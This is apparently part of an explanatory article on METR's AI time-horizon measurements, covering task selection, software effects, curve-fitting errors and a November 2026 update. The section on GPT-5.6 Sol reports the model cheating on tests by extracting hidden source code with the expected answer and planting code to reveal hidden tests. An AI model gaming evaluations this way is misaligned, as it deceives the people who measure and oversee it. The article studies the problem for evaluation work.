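Changing the tasks or the software made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. The new tasks lengthened o3's horizon by 23% with the Vivaria software and 53% with Inspect. For GPT-4o, switching the software on the old tasks shortened the horizon about as much as switching the tasks did.

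METR also compared the two sets of results on the old tasks directly. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria, so they were probably somewhat sensitive to its prompts and tools. Only three individual tasks showed a significant difference. METR concluded that most of the change in the estimates came from the new tasks and random variation between runs, and relatively little from the software.

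This is a reasonable reading of the results, though GPT-4o is an exception and the comparison didn't include GPT-5, which gained the most. The new software can't explain the drop for the March 2023 GPT-4, because METR had run that model on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew it.

### No fixed rule for choosing tasks

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. The 73 additions were HCAST tasks that the original paper had left out and that had since passed METR's quality checks. METR added them because they were ready, without sampling from a stated $Q$. It had previously described its aims, for instance as measuring skills for research or software engineering, but such a description doesn't specify how much each kind of work should count.

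Measuring difficulty in human time was meant to reduce this problem, and it does account for some new tasks being longer than others. But it can't account for models being worse at one kind of work than at another that takes people just as long. One of the original paper's main authors, writing on METR's website, reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for the software and research tasks. A model with an eight-hour horizon on those tasks would have a horizon of about 5 to 12 minutes on visual computer use. Adding a few dozen visual tasks could therefore shorten every model's reported horizon. The tasks METR added were much more similar to the old ones, but the recent doubling time still changed by a fifth.

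He also mentions a possible selection bias. METR's staff mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. If they predict this well, models will tend to solve the new tasks on schedule, and the set will leave out work that models won't master for a decade.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems to examine how the time the 228 tasks take humans relates to their difficulty for AI. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In version 1.1, GPT-4o has a horizon of about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of about an hour. Part of the fast growth since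 2024 may come from models' horizons passing through this flat range.

### Fourteen tasks with public topics

Shortly before the revision, a forum post called *How to game the METR plot* argued that people were reading far too much into results from the old task set. The leading models of 2025 had horizons of roughly one to four hours, and only 14 tasks were in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but never on the six tasks of two to four hours, and its measured horizon was 59 minutes.

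The post also pointed out that the public paper on HCAST describes the topic of each task. Most tasks in the decisive range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer that wanted a longer horizon could train on similar problems. It could also do so unintentionally, since AI companies were already working on those skills for other reasons.

According to a comment under the post, GPT-5 had an average score of about 70% and Opus 4.5 about 75%, while Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long. If every task counted equally, those five points would be eight or nine of the 170 tasks, and each additional solved task would lengthen the horizon by about 8.5%. On this rough estimate, solving all of the 14 tasks instead of half would lengthen a model's horizon by about 77%.

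Another objection in the post was that METR's logistic curve might produce the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied with a different curve that still gave exponential growth. A second commenter estimated success rates from nearby tasks only, without assuming any overall curve, and found wider intervals but a similar trend. The logistic curve therefore doesn't seem to be responsible for the trend.

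The objection about the number of tasks found more support. One of the original paper's authors replied that the limited number and distribution of tasks was near the top of his list of reasons people overrate or misinterpret time horizons. In the article on METR's website, he says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He defends the long-run growth rate, rather than any particular model's horizon, as the important result.

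Version 1.1 partly addressed the criticism. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But all the added tasks also came from HCAST, so the revision did little about the topics being public. The incentive to do well on the chart has also grown. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time horizons.

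METR later checked whether public tasks inflate the results. The instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public. Leaving these out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon estimate. The check helps detect the effect of leaked solutions, but it can't rule out the training that the post describes, because a developer can also know the topics of the private tasks.

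### Near the longest tasks

The long tasks METR added were hard enough for the newest models only for a short time. None of the 228 tasks takes people more than 30 hours, and in March 2026 METR estimated that Opus 4.6, which it had added to its chart the month before, has a horizon of about 12 hours. When a model fails few of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve fitted to its results.

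METR demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that the model solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve less steep, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

An error in METR's analysis had a similar effect. Until March 3, 2026, the fitting program penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. This tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, so it exaggerated growth somewhat. Correcting the error lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

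The human times for the longest tasks are also a weak point. METR calculates that about 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high on average, since an overestimate can put a shorter task among the longest. Correcting for this could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that this correction is uncertain. METR considers the choice of tasks, the between-task term in the earlier variance formula, the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

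The growth rate is more stable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different treatments of the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis did not vary which tasks were in the set. METR's revision changed both the tasks and the software, and shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%.

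On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on version 1.1. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

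The estimated horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 131 days, that gap equals about 20 months of progress. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, although no task in the test is longer than 30 hours.

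Each way of scoring these attempts has a drawback. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The January revision had dealt with tasks that were easy to exploit, but the remaining tasks still had loopholes that a later model could find.

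METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and from other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI that Sol was not significantly beyond the other leading models. That may well be right, but if METR has to use the trend to interpret a result, that result can't also test whether the trend continues.

### The update of November 2026

On November 20, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires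 judgment than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

This goes further than the January revision, which added more software tasks whose answers a program could check. Choosing which evaluation to build is part of AI research, so the new tasks cover work that the old ones missed. They also make human time a less reliable guide to difficulty, because a model may fail at a judgment that takes an expert an hour and succeed at a day of coding. If METR calculated one horizon from both kinds of task, a model could get a much shorter horizon than on version 1.1 without getting worse. Measuring that effect would require running the same models on both sets.
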